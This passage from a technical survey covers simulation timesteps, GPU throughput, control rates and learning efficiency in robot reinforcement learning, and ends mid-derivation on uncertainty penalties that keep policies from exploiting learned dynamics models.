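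Suppose that in each physics step, collision detection takes 1 unit of computing time and each solver iteration takes 0.5 units, while the policy and learning take 8 units per policy step. With a 5 ms timestep, a control rate of 50 Hz and 4 iterations, the decimation is 4, so the physics takes 4 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 12 units per policy step. The total is 20 units, 60 per cent of it physics. With a 1 ms timestep, the decimation is 20, the physics takes 60 units and the total is 68. Training for the same number of policy steps takes 3.4 times as long, so a ten-hour run becomes a 34-hour run.

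Raising the iterations from 4 to 16 at the 5 ms timestep takes 44 units of computing time, only 2.2 times the original total, because the engine doesn't repeat the collision check. Making both changes takes 188 units, 9.4 times the original. Substeps that share one collision check take about as much computing time as the same number of iterations and often remove more error.

In general, if physics takes a share s of the time and its cost rises by a factor k, training takes 1 + s × (k − 1) times as long:

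| Share of time spent on physics | 5 ms to 2 ms | 5 ms to 1 ms | 5 ms to 0.5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 times as long | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 60% | 1.9 times | 3.4 times | 6.4 times |
| 99% | 2.5 times | 5.0 times | 9.9 times |

Slower control also increases the computing time per policy step. At 10 Hz with a 5 ms timestep, the decimation is again 20, so each policy step takes 68 units instead of 20. But a simulated second takes 680 units instead of 1,000, because the policy runs less often.

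### How much of the time physics takes

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest breakdown of computing time in *MIMIC-MJX*. They train policies to reproduce the recorded movements of animals, using MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. With 4,096 simulated rats on an NVIDIA RTX 5090, one policy step took 27.7 microseconds per rat, and physics accounted for 27.4 of them. For a fruit fly, physics took 16.5 of 16.6 microseconds, which is also 99 per cent. These figures exclude the time for updating the network, but Zhang and colleagues describe generating experience as by far the larger part of training.

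Other learning algorithms spend much more time on the network. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) used one that also learns to predict the robot's motion and improves the policy on those predictions. With 4,096 simulated humanoids, it completed 153 million policy steps in about 50 minutes, or 51,000 a second. In their benchmarks without learning, humanoid simulations of the same size ran at 244,000 to 339,000 policy steps a second, so simulation took roughly 15 to 21 per cent of the training time. This estimate is rough because the graphics cards and tasks differed, but it suggests that cutting the time step from 5 ms to 1 ms would have less than doubled the training time.

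### Measured speeds

Al-Hafez and colleagues also provide the most carefully matched throughput figures. They simulated the Unitree G1 humanoid on an RTX 4090 with a 5 ms timestep, a decimation of 4, zero actions and no learning. They rebuilt one task from mjlab and one from MuJoCo Playground, a suite of robot-learning tasks, and ran each in the original software and their own. Besides MJX, they tested MuJoCo Warp, a newer GPU version of MuJoCo.

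The table converts their figures and others to common units. The G1 rows are for 8,192 robots in the original software, and the animal rows are for 4,096 animals. The last row is for BDX, the two-legged robot that Tsounis and colleagues simulated in Kamino.

| Simulation | Graphics card | Timestep | Solver iterations | Physics timesteps per second | Simulated seconds per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
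| G1, mjlab's task, MuJoCo Warp | RTX 4090 | 5 ms | up to 10 | 1.57 million | 7,860 |
| G1, Playground's task, MuJoCo Warp | RTX 4090 | 5 ms | up to 3 | 2.62 million | 13,080 |
| G1, Playground's task, MJX | RTX 4090 | 5 ms | up to 3 | 0.87 million | 4,350 |
| Rat, MJX | RTX 5090 | 2 ms | up to 5 | 0.18 million | 366 |
| Fruit fly, MJX | RTX 5090 | 0.2 ms | up to 5 | 0.60 million | 119 |
| BDX, Kamino | RTX Pro 6000 | not given | 100 | 0.24 million | unknown |

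Playground's task ran 1.7 times as fast as mjlab's on the same engine. Its lower iteration limit probably contributed, but it also uses a simpler collision model and reserves room for fewer contacts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much time each iteration takes.

The fly simulation is the best example of very fine physics, with 5,000 timesteps per simulated second, ten times as many as the rat simulation. It still produced simulated time at a third of the rat simulation's rate, because each timestep took about 30% as much computing time, even though the fly's body has more joints. The solvers may explain much of this difference, since the rat simulation used Newton's method and the fly simulation used the conjugate gradient method.

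Training with physics this fine can still take less than an hour. The fly's policy needed about 120 million policy steps to reach 95 per cent of its best score, which takes 33 minutes at 16.6 microseconds per step. With a 2 ms timestep, it would take just over three minutes, assuming that each timestep took the same computing time and that the simulation stayed stable for a body that light. In a separate test, training a fly to the 95 per cent level took 40 minutes, compared with 297 minutes for an earlier system that ran its physics on CPUs and used a different learning algorithm.

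### Why spare capacity does not pay for shorter timesteps

A graphics processor is fast because it does many calculations at once, but one robot's timesteps have to run in order because each starts from the result of the one before. Zhang and colleagues found that a policy step took 8.7 ms with one simulated rat, 16.1 ms with 256, and 111.8 ms with 4,096. Most of the processor is idle with one rat, so adding 255 more less than doubles the time. Running five times as many timesteps would still take about five times as long.

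Adding robots can therefore recover some of the speed lost to a shorter timestep, as long as the processor has spare capacity. Increasing the number of rats from 256 to 1,024 raised the simulated time per second by 90 per cent, but increasing it to 4,096 added only another 21 per cent. The learning algorithm also limits the benefit of adding robots. Rudin and colleagues found that their algorithm performed poorly when each robot contributed fewer than 25 consecutive policy steps per update. Once each robot is at that minimum, adding more robots makes each update larger and slower.

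### Waiting for the slowest robot

Many solvers stop as soon as the remaining error is small enough. Some robots in a batch finish early, but the next timestep usually can't begin until the last robot has finished. Suppose one robot in a thousand needs 50 iterations in a given timestep and the rest need 5. A batch of 4,096 then contains at least one slow robot in 98 per cent of timesteps, and those timesteps take 50 rounds of iterations, although the average robot needs about 5.

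Kamino stops computing a robot's forces once they have converged. This frees capacity for the other robots and saves a lot of time when the processor is full, but the batch still waits for the slowest robot. A fixed iteration count avoids the wait by giving every robot the same amount of work, but it leaves the largest errors in the hardest contacts.

Tsounis and colleagues also saw throughput fall and recover repeatedly as they added robots. They attribute this to graphics processors handling work in waves. If one wave has room for 1,000 robots, 1,001 robots need a second wave and take about as long as 2,000. A small change in the number of robots can therefore distort a comparison between two settings.

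### Contacts and memory

The time spent on collisions depends heavily on how the engine checks for contacts. With self-collision on, the G1 has 502 pairs of shapes that might touch. MJX checks every pair at every timestep, while MuJoCo Warp first discards pairs that are far apart. With 8,192 robots, MJX ran at 7,600 policy steps a second, slower than eight CPU cores simulating one robot each. When Al-Hafez and colleagues allowed contacts only between the feet and the floor, 14 pairs remained and MJX ran up to 9.4 times as fast. The same change altered MuJoCo Warp's speed by less than 5 per cent.

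Zhang and colleagues removed contacts for this reason, keeping mainly those between the ends of the limbs and the ground. They argue that this did no harm because their policies copy recorded movements in which the limbs rarely collide, but they acknowledge that it affects behaviour with self-contact, such as grooming. A policy rewarded only for speed has no recording to follow, so it could learn to swing one leg through another. Removing contacts to offset the extra computing time of a shorter timestep may therefore reduce one kind of physical error while introducing another.

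The number of contacts also changes during training. Rudin and colleagues found that simulation took twice as long in the first minutes as at the end. Untrained robots fell often, touched the ground with their knees and bodies, and stood close together. PhysX detects contacts between neighbouring robots even when the simulation ignores those contacts. A speed test with a trained policy will therefore underestimate how long simulation takes early in training.

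Memory limits how many robots can be simulated more than it limits how fine the physics can be. A shorter timestep needs almost no extra memory because the engine overwrites each state with the next, but the engine must reserve memory for every possible contact. With 8,192 robots and full self-collision, MJX used 16.6 GiB of the RTX 4090's 24 GB. Allowing only foot contacts cut this to 2.6 GiB. Rudin and colleagues needed about 6 GB for 4,096 robots on rough ground, and Tsounis and colleagues report that memory was not the main bottleneck for any robot they tested.

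Reserving too little space for contacts is risky. If an engine drops contacts that don't fit, bodies can pass through each other, and a policy could exploit this by touching many surfaces at once. Playground's standard settings on MuJoCo Warp left room for 8 contacts, all of which the G1 uses when standing, so Al-Hafez and colleagues doubled the limit for their tests.

### The motor model behind a 5 ms timestep

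The longest usable timestep may depend on a part of the simulation outside the physics engine. Rudin and colleagues wanted as few timesteps as possible when they trained ANYmal to walk, and settled on a timestep of 5 ms, with four timesteps per decision. The physics engine could have taken longer timesteps, but the neural network that computes the motor torques became unstable. They write that they could not use a "smaller" timestep, but the context requires "larger", since longer timesteps save computation.

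Their torque network behaves much like a PD controller that updates once per timestep, so a longer timestep makes it react to older joint angles. It also carries memory from one timestep to the next. Changing the timestep in either direction changes how much time that memory covers, so the network would probably need retraining. The formula leaves out the computing time this retraining would add to finer physics.

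"Learning to Walk in Minutes" reports training its main policy for 147 million policy steps in under 20 minutes on an RTX A6000. That is more than 122,000 policy steps a second, including learning. If physics took 60 per cent of the time, reducing the timestep from 5 ms to 1 ms would extend training from 20 minutes to 68. That is easy to accept for a final policy but inconvenient for an engineer who retrains many times a day to adjust the reward.

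### Letting the timestep vary

A simulation needs its shortest timesteps only at difficult moments, such as when a foot hits the ground. A variable-step integrator, like the one in Sims's later simulator, adjusts the timestep based on its estimated error. This method is poorly suited to GPUs because different robots then need different numbers of timesteps.

Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* that varying the timestep can save computing time. They built a GPU simulator called Bolt and used it to train a simulated sprinter with 136 muscles. The sprinter's stiff muscles and spring contacts require short timesteps. The timestep ranged from 0.1 ms to 33 ms, the full interval between two decisions. Bolt stopped computing each copy of the sprinter when it reached the end of that interval, which left more capacity for the remaining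 copies.

Wang and colleagues report up to ten times the throughput of a fixed timestep at comparable accuracy. On an RTX 6000 PRO, Bolt produced 1,000 simulated seconds per second with about 4,000 sprinters and nearly 1,800 with 32,000. In the smaller run, it evaluated the equations of motion 1.6 million times a second, or 1,600 times per simulated second. A fixed timestep of 0.1 ms needs at least 10,000 evaluations per simulated second, so at the same evaluation rate it would produce at most 160 simulated seconds per second. The calculated gain is therefore about sixfold, within the reported range.

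The detailed comparison used a timestep of 0.1 ms for the fixed-step method, the longest that stayed stable for every sprinter. This matches the methods more clearly on stability than on accuracy. The comparison also included a run of the sprinter in MuJoCo Warp, which stayed stable at 0.4 ms but does more work per timestep. The variable-step method was the fastest at every batch size.

The gain from a variable timestep would probably be smaller for an ordinary walking robot. Suppose a simulation needs a short timestep during contact and can use one ten times as long otherwise. If contact takes up 10 per cent of the simulated time, a variable timestep cuts computation by a factor of 5.3. At 50 per cent the factor is 1.8, and a robot that always has a foot on the ground may gain almost nothing. Engines with rigid contacts, such as PhysX, can also use longer timesteps to begin with.

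A variable timestep gives the policy some influence over the physics, as with the vibrating soft robots. But an error-controlled integrator sets the timestep based on its estimated error, not the robot's body, so a policy can exploit only errors that the estimate misses.

Accurate integration did not stop the sprinters from exploiting errors in the body model. In an early version, some hip muscles resisted stretching with up to four times their maximum active force. Policies used this false resistance to correct hip rotation instead of coordinating the muscles. They also exploited a contact point under the heel that had too much grip and leverage. Wang and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the model. Shorter timesteps would have used more computing time without fixing either one.

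### Why published speeds are hard to compare

Projects measure simulation speed differently. A "step" in the LocoMuJoCo benchmark is a policy step containing four physics timesteps, while a "sample" in the Kamino benchmark is a single physics timestep. NVIDIA's figure of 900,000 decisions a second for Isaac Lab includes learning and was measured on eight processors, while the LocoMuJoCo figures exclude learning and were measured on one.

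A count of timesteps per second shows how fast a policy gains experience only if the length of each timestep is known. Tsounis and colleagues measured 6.1 million timesteps a second for BDX in MuJoCo Warp, 580,000 in XPBD and 240,000 in Kamino, but they don't state the timestep for this comparison. At 5 ms, 6.1 million timesteps are 30,500 simulated seconds, but at 1 ms they are only 6,100.

The iteration count also affects reported speed. In the worked example, a timestep with 16 iterations takes three times as long to compute as one with 4, so the same engine can look three times as fast if its developers report only the 4-iteration setting. Tsounis and colleagues fixed Kamino's count at 100 and turned off early stopping. This makes the result repeatable, but Kamino probably runs faster in normal use. They don't give the counts for the other two engines.

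Simulators using the same timestep can differ in accuracy, even when every setting is stated. For the animatronic figure, which has many closed loops, Kamino was stable at 5 ms, while MuJoCo Warp and XPBD needed 0.2 ms, or 25 times as many timesteps. On BDX, MuJoCo Warp computed timesteps about 25 times as fast as Kamino. If that ratio held for the animatronic figure, MuJoCo Warp and Kamino would take about the same time to simulate one second of motion. For BDX, which has no closed loops, MuJoCo Warp keeps most of its speed advantage unless it needs a much shorter timestep than Kamino.

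*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these differences by running seven simulators with the same 10 ms timestep on the same RTX 5070. It times only the physics, in two scenes: a falling stack of 27 cubes and a robot arm moving to random targets. The results show which engine computes a 10 ms timestep fastest. Someone who wants finer physics instead needs to know how long each engine takes to simulate one second with an error below a chosen limit.

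Released code sometimes includes details that a paper omits. For the survey of dexterous hands, Abuelsamen read reward functions from code as well as papers, and the same approach would work for timesteps and iteration counts. Papers in this field often omit basic details. The survey found the number of trials behind a success rate for only 70 of the 113 methods. Such counts are lower bounds because the survey may have missed values that the papers reported.

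## Do conservative settings make a policy learn more slowly?

A shorter physics timestep makes each decision take longer to simulate, but the policy doesn't necessarily need more decisions to learn. A shorter policy step adds decisions and makes it harder for the learning algorithm to identify which of them earned the reward. Stiff contacts and tight limits can also slow learning by preventing an untrained robot from ever finding the rewarded behaviour by chance. Some projects therefore train first in loose or coarse physics, then in strict physics.

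### Physics timesteps and decisions

A learning algorithm collects one sample per decision, consisting of an observation, an action and the reward that follows. The table shows how many samples a 20-second attempt produces.

| Physics timestep | Decimation | Control rate | Physics timesteps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 4 | 50 Hz | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 ms | 20 | 50 Hz | 20,000 | 1,000 |
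| 1 ms | 4 | 250 Hz | 20,000 | 5,000 |

If the decimation rises in proportion as the timestep falls, the policy still makes the same number of decisions per episode. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* does this, so its four robots all make 50 decisions a second even though their timesteps differ.

Finer physics could still indirectly change the number of samples a policy needs. If it removes an easily found exploit, the policy has to learn a legitimate behaviour, which may be harder to learn. Learning may speed up if finer physics removes spikes in the contact forces, because rewards become less noisy. No published experiment appears to have measured either effect at a fixed control rate.

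### More decisions, noisier gradients

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a standard algorithm for training robots, add random noise to each action and then make the actions that preceded high returns more likely. The return also depends on luck and on every other action, so each decision adds some noise to the estimate of how the policy should change.

Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that this noise can grow without bound as the policy step shrinks. For the simplest version of the method,

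variance of the gradient estimate ≥ T × c / (δ × σ²)

Here T is the length of an attempt, δ is the policy step and σ is the standard deviation of the action noise. The constant c is the variance in the return that comes from randomness in the environment when the action noise is fixed. The proof is for a single parameter, a constant added to every action. The gradient estimate for this parameter is the return times the sum of the noise values, and the variance of that sum is proportional to the number of decisions, T/δ.

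Going from 50 to 200 Hz quadruples this bound. The true gradient for the same parameter hardly changes, because a constant shift in the command affects the robot about equally at both rates. If the variance follows the bound, averaging out the noise takes four times as many attempts. Each attempt also contains four times as many decisions, so the policy needs 16 times as many samples.

Practical algorithms do better than this by crediting each action only with later rewards and subtracting a predicted return. PPO does both, but Park and colleagues measured its gradient variance on eight MuJoCo tasks and found that the variance still grew as the policy step shrank.

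More frequent decisions also make exploration harder, because independent random actions cancel out. In their example, a point moves at a speed of 1 for two seconds, with its direction set randomly to left or right at each decision. It earns a reward only if it ends at least 1 unit from where it started. This happens in 4 per cent of attempts at 10 decisions a second, in 0.2 per cent at 20, and in less than one in a million at 50.

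Larger noise can compensate. If the control rate quadruples, doubling σ keeps the variance bound and the typical distance travelled the same. But the random jumps in the commands are then twice as large and four times as frequent, which is hard to combine with action filters and tight limits.

### Q-values that stop distinguishing actions

Other algorithms learn a Q-function, which gives the return to expect from taking a certain action now and following the policy afterwards. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that the Q-values of all actions in a given state converge as the policy step shrinks. During one policy step of length δ, an action can earn reward and move the robot only in proportion to δ, so

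Q(state, action) = V(state) + δ × A(state, action)

V is the value of the state under the policy, and A is the gain or loss per second from taking this action instead of the policy's own choice. If one action is better than another by 1 point of reward per second, its Q-value is higher by 0.1 at 10 Hz, 0.02 at 50 Hz and 0.005 at 200 Hz. A neural network with typical errors of 0.01 would usually rank the two actions correctly at 50 Hz but often rank them wrongly at 200 Hz.

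The proposed remedy, Deep Advantage Updating, learns the value function V and the advantage function A separately, so that the differences in A between actions stay the same size at every control rate. It also makes the learning rate proportional to the policy step.

Researchers are still working on both problems. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025) propose an algorithm without random policies and report that it learns faster and more stably than existing methods over a range of policy steps. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) investigates when theoretical guarantees for value-based learning do not weaken as decisions become more frequent.

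### Converting the discount factor

The discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of future rewards once per decision. An engineer who changes the control rate therefore has to convert it, so that a reward a given number of seconds away keeps the same weight:

new γ = old γ ^ (new policy step / old policy step)

A discount factor of 0.99 at 50 Hz is equivalent to 0.99^(5/20), or about 0.9975, at 200 Hz. The last column of the table shows how soon a reward loses half its weight if the factor stays at 0.99. If the factor is converted for each rate, a reward always loses half its weight in 1.4 seconds.

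| Control rate | Converted discount factor | Time to half weight at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.951 | 6.9 s |
| 50 Hz | 0.99 | 1.4 s |
| 200 Hz | 0.9975 | 0.34 s |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.9995 | 0.07 s |

Without the conversion, a reward one second away keeps 61 per cent of its weight at 50 Hz but only 13 per cent at 200 Hz. Training at 200 Hz then gives the policy little incentive to prepare a jump or recover from a stumble.

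*Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) trains simulated legged robots at 3 to 20 Hz and uses the simpler rule γ = 1 − δ/τ, where τ is a fixed time. With τ set to 2 seconds, this also gives 0.9975 at 200 Hz. At 3 Hz it gives 0.833 instead of 0.846, so the two rules differ noticeably only at very low rates.

Other settings that depend on the number of decisions also need adjusting when the policy step changes. If a task pays a reward at every decision, the reward should be multiplied by the policy step. Otherwise, quadrupling the decision rate will quadruple the return. Algorithms that reuse old samples store them in a buffer of fixed size. Tallec and colleagues' buffer held a million samples, which is about 14 hours of simulated time at a policy step of 50 ms but only 33 minutes at 2 ms.

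### Experiments with shorter policy steps

Tallec and colleagues compared Deep Advantage Updating with DDPG, a common Q-function method for continuous actions, on simulated pendulums and walking robots. On two of the robots, Ant and Half-Cheetah, they shortened the policy step from 50 ms to 2 ms and converted the discount factor for both algorithms. Because they plotted progress against simulated time, the 2 ms runs had 25 times as many decisions to learn from as the 50 ms runs at the same point on the plot. DDPG still did worse on both robots as the policy step shrank.

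Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at every policy step on the pendulum, a two-legged walker and Ant. On Half-Cheetah, its results still depended on the policy step. Tallec and colleagues suggest that this robot can settle into several poor gaits, such as walking on its head or back, which break the smoothness assumed in their theory.

Park and colleagues found a similar decline for policy-gradient methods. They trained PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on eight MuJoCo tasks, with policy steps from 50 ms down to 0.5 ms and eight runs per setting. Both algorithms did worse at short policy steps, even when the researchers converted the discount factor and kept each attempt the same simulated length. Making PPO's learning rate proportional to the policy step did not solve the problem, which they attribute to poor exploration.

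A setting that was not adjusted for step length may also have contributed. PPO evaluates an action using both the rewards that followed it and a network's prediction of later rewards, and the parameter λ sets the balance. The paper lists a single value of 0.95, at which the weight on observed rewards halves about every 14 decisions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, that is about 110 ms at the usual policy step of 8 ms, but 7 ms at a step of 0.5 ms. The short-step runs therefore depended much more on the network's predictions.

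Their own method, safe action repetition, makes the number of decisions depend on the robot's motion instead of elapsed time. The policy outputs an action and a radius, and the robot repeats the action until its state has changed by more than that radius. Performance stayed about the same across most policy step lengths and was often best at the shortest. At the shortest steps, it also needed about 17.6 times fewer decisions than Deep Advantage Updating.

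Unlike the adaptive policy of Sukhija and colleagues, this method responds to a push in the middle of a repetition, because the push moves the robot out of the radius and triggers a new decision. But a false contact that suddenly changes the robot's velocity would also trigger one, so the method could let a policy react to the brief errors that slow control usually misses. Park and colleagues didn't measure exploitation.

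These experiments also don't completely isolate the effect of the control rate. A policy can't choose actions more often than the physics advances, so a policy step of 0.5 ms requires a physics timestep of 0.5 ms or less. Some of the lost reward could have come from physics errors that the shorter timestep removed.

Slower control also does not always make learning easier. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compared policies that decide every 32 ms with policies that decide every 128 ms. With the longer interval, reward has to be attributed to fewer decisions, but each poor decision affects more of the motion. The paper's method kept most of its performance at the slower rate, while the other controllers lost more. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026), a learned policy sets when each foot lifts, and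 a motion planner uses that timing. Legged robots often learned to stand still when the decision rate was badly chosen, but robots that could also roll on wheels learned successfully at almost any decision rate.

### A hidden timestep change in Brax

A published learning curve can depend on a timestep that the researchers did not know they were using. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) trained very deep networks to steer simulated robots to a goal. The researchers noticed that a humanoid needed fewer decisions to reach slightly better performance with the versions of the simulation packages Brax and MJX used for the paper than with another version of the packages. They attributed the difference to the package versions but did not identify what in them caused it.

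Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers with Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, traced it to the timestep. The code for the humanoid task changes the physics timestep from 3 ms to 1.5 ms. Up to version 0.10.3, Brax kept a second copy of the timestep that this change did not reach, so the simulation still ran at 3 ms. From version 0.10.4 it runs at 1.5 ms, but the task's code does not show this difference between versions.

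The decimation was 10 in both versions, so the policy step also halved, from 30 ms to 15 ms. Klein and colleagues trained their humanoid for 300 million decisions, which is 52 days of simulated time at 15 ms and would have been 104 days at 30 ms. If both versions used the same discount factor, the newer one also discounted future rewards twice as fast in simulated time.

Even an identical gait would get a different score if the policy step changed, because the benchmark counts the decisions during which the robot is at its goal. If an attempt lasts 1,000 decisions and the humanoid takes 5 seconds to arrive, it scores 833 with a 30 ms policy step and 667 with a 15 ms step.

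Klein and colleagues ran the task at 1.5 ms, and their result for an ordinary network matched the earlier paper's curve for the newer Brax version. This supports their explanation, although they don't report a run in the newer version with the timestep set back to 3 ms. We also can't tell from this case whether finer physics slowed learning, because the control rate changed at the same time. The earlier paper's main finding, that deeper networks do better, held in both versions, and Klein and colleagues say the error affected only the basic humanoid task. Dividing the simulated time by the number of decisions would have exposed the error at the start of a run.

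### How strict settings affect exploration

With stiff contact, the reward may not reflect how close an attempt came to success. In a soft simulated socket, a peg that is slightly off centre can still sink in a little and earn partial reward for depth. In a rigid socket, the same peg stops at the rim and earns no more than one that misses widely. The policy then has to get the peg into the hole by chance before it can learn from the reward.

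Tight limits can have the same effect. The Solo-12 policy whose attempts ended whenever it broke a limit earned no reward, and some of Abdolhosseini's simulated characters failed to walk when their torque limits were too low.

An action filter reduces exploration more gently. With a = 0.8, a low-pass filter shrinks independent noise in the target positions to a third of its size. It also makes each random deviation last longer, as in the correlated noise that Tallec and colleagues use to explore at high control rates. Tripling the noise before the filter would restore its size, if the clipping limits allow the larger noise.

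Strict settings can also help a policy learn, as they did when Tang and colleagues discarded or down-weighted peg-insertion attempts in which the simulated parts overlapped deeply. A loose setting helps only when the easy, false solution it allows leads towards the real one.

### Starting loose and ending strict

In *Robot Parkour Learning*, Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) deliberately used unrealistic physics to teach small four-legged robots to climb, leap, crawl under barriers and tilt through narrow gaps. In the first stage of training, the robot could pass through obstacles but received a penalty for every point of its body inside them, and the penalty rose with depth. The obstacles became more difficult as the robot learned to avoid passing through them. In the second stage, the obstacles were solid.

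The researchers multiplied the penalty by the robot's forward speed so that the policy could not exploit it by sprinting through obstacles. Crossing half a metre of obstacle takes 0.5 seconds at 1 m/s and 0.25 seconds at 2 m/s, so under a penalty per second, doubling the speed would have halved the total. Multiplying by speed makes it a penalty per metre.

The table shows success rates in simulation with solid obstacles, for policies that received exact information about each obstacle.

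| Skill | Solid obstacles from the start | Penetrable obstacles first |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 0% | 95% |
| Leaping | 0% | 82% |
| Crawling | 93% | 100% |
| Tilting | 86% | 100% |

When obstacles were solid from the start, the robots got stuck in front of the hardest ones and never learned to cross them. A standard exploration bonus, which rewards the policy for reaching states that are hard to predict, did not help with climbing or leaping. Zhuang and colleagues then trained a single camera-based policy to imitate all the skills. A real robot using this policy climbed a 40 cm obstacle, about one and a half times its height, in eight of ten trials.

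Kadokawa, Tahara and Matsubara (2024), in *Progressive-Resolution Policy Distillation*, used a loose-to-strict schedule to save computing time. They taught a robot arm with a bucket to dig rocks out of simulated soil made of boxes. The boxes started at 70 mm across and shrank by 10 mm each time the policy reached 95 per cent success, down to 10 mm. This schedule changes the spatial resolution rather than the timestep, but the trade-off is the same. One simulation step took 0.24 ms of computing time with the largest boxes and 5.03 ms with the smallest.

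Training with the schedule took 90 minutes, compared with 600 minutes using only the finest soil. It needed more samples in total, but most came from the coarse simulations, which take less compute. Larger jumps in resolution required about 1.5 times as many samples, and moving on before the policy had mastered a stage also increased the number.

The main risk of such a schedule is that a policy learns an exploit early and keeps it. An exploit that stops working altogether, such as a parkour robot walking through a wall that has since been made solid, should disappear because it no longer earns reward. A habit that still works, but less well, is more likely to survive. A gait learned on a soft floor might remain stable on a hard one but be slower than the best gait. If every small change to it lowers the reward, further training won't replace it.

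The excavation results show no sign of this. In 540 trials with real rocks, the policy trained on the schedule succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time, compared with 88.5 per cent for policies trained only in the finest soil, a difference of about two trials. Policies trained only in the coarsest soil succeeded 64.3 per cent of the time, so the later stages of the schedule corrected errors learned in the coarse simulation. Random variation in friction, masses and sensor errors mattered even more. Without it, the scheduled policy succeeded only 51.7 per cent of the time.

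The way Kadokawa and colleagues pass a policy from one stage to the next may also help. At each new resolution, a penalty keeps the policy close to its predecessor, but only while the predecessor's actions have higher estimated value. The algorithm estimates this value in the new, finer simulation, so the penalty stops favoring earlier behavior that works less well there.

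## Can a penalty on uncertainty stop policies from exploiting a learned dynamics model?

A penalty on uncertainty can stop a policy from exploiting a learned dynamics model, but the result depends heavily on the penalty's weight, and the uncertainty has to rise where the model's predictions are wrong. On one quadruped, policies exploited the model at half the best weight and stood still at twice the best weight. When an independent researcher rebuilt that system with the penalty, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. On simulated benchmarks, a method without a penalty now comes close to the best methods that have one.

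### A simulator that runs on its own predictions

A physics engine computes a robot's next state from equations, whereas a learned dynamics model predicts it from recorded examples. The Robotic World Model (RWM) is a learned dynamics model for the quadruped ANYmal D. It uses the last 32 states and joint commands to predict the state 0.02 seconds later. Each state contains 45 numbers, such as joint angles, joint torques and the body's velocity.

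To simulate a longer motion, the software feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input, while the policy chooses the actions. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then improves the policy using this imagined experience. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) runs 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps, or two seconds, before each policy update.

The model takes its own predictions as input, so a small error at one step distorts the input to the next. To account for this, RWM's training has the network predict eight steps in a row from its own predictions and averages the error over all eight. The alternative, teacher forcing, gives the network the true recorded state at every step. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) compared the two methods on recordings left out of training. The teacher-forced models had 10 per cent less error one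 step ahead, but twice as much after 100 steps and five times as much after 368, so testing only one step ahead would favour the worse simulator.

A learned dynamics model is trained on recordings that cover only some of the motions a robot can make. For other motions it has to extrapolate, and some of its errors make the predicted reward too high. An algorithm that searches for high predicted reward will find these errors, through the same selection effect as in simulation optimisation bias. In a physics engine, errors tend to be largest in extreme motion, but in a learned model they can appear wherever the data are sparse.

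In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a dynamics model on data from a single finished walking policy for a two-legged robot. The model predicted that a different policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in a physics simulator. The researchers then varied the number of policies that collected the data, while keeping the total at 40,000 transitions. Policies fine-tuned in the resulting models earned a normalised return of 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50, and 0.90 with data from 320.

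### Subtracting the disagreement

A common way to find out where the data are thin is to train several networks on the same recordings, each with different random starting weights or a different resampling of the data. Where data are plentiful, the networks agree. Where data are thin, each fills the gap in its own way. The spread of their predictions, u, serves as the uncertainty, and the policy trains on

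penalised reward = r − λu

where r is the predicted reward and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can take an ordinary step or a leap, and its reward is its forward speed in metres per second. Five networks predict speeds of 0.85, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.15 for the step, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. For the leap they predict 0.85, 1.35, 1.60, 1.85 and 2.35, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

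| λ | Step: 1.0 − 0.1λ | Leap: 1.6 − 0.5λ | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Leap |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Leap |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Step |
| 12 | −0.2 | −4.4 | Neither |

The policy switches from leaping to walking when λ rises above 1.5. A smaller weight lets the policy exploit the model if the real robot would fall when it leaps, but a larger one gives up 0.6 m/s if the real robot would leap at 1.6 m/s. The penalty is the same in both cases because u measures the networks' uncertainty about the leap, not whether their average prediction is too high. Standing still has zero reward and zero uncertainty, so it scores higher than walking once λ exceeds 10.

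Disagreement also misses any error that all the networks share. If no recording contains a fall, all five networks may predict that the robot stays upright when it would fall, and u will be close to zero.

### When the penalty guarantees a minimum return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, prove that a large enough penalty makes the model's score a lower limit on the policy's real return. Write η(π) for the real return of policy π, η̂(π) for its return in the model, and γ for the discount factor. V is the real value of a state, meaning the return that the policy would earn from there in reality. For each state and action, let G be the average V of the predicted next state minus the average V of the true next state. Then

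η̂(π) − η(π) = γ × E[G]

Here E is a discounted sum over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The whole gap between imagined and real return is therefore a sum of one-step errors, each measured by how much it changes the value of the next state. Rearranging gives

η(π) = E[r − γG] ≥ E[r − γ|G|]

Nobody knows G, because it depends on the real value function. But if no reward is larger than r_max in size, no value can exceed r_max / (1 − γ). So |G| is at most that number times d, a distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state. If u is at least as large as d for every state and action, and λ = γ × r_max / (1 − γ), then

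η(π) ≥ E[r − λu]

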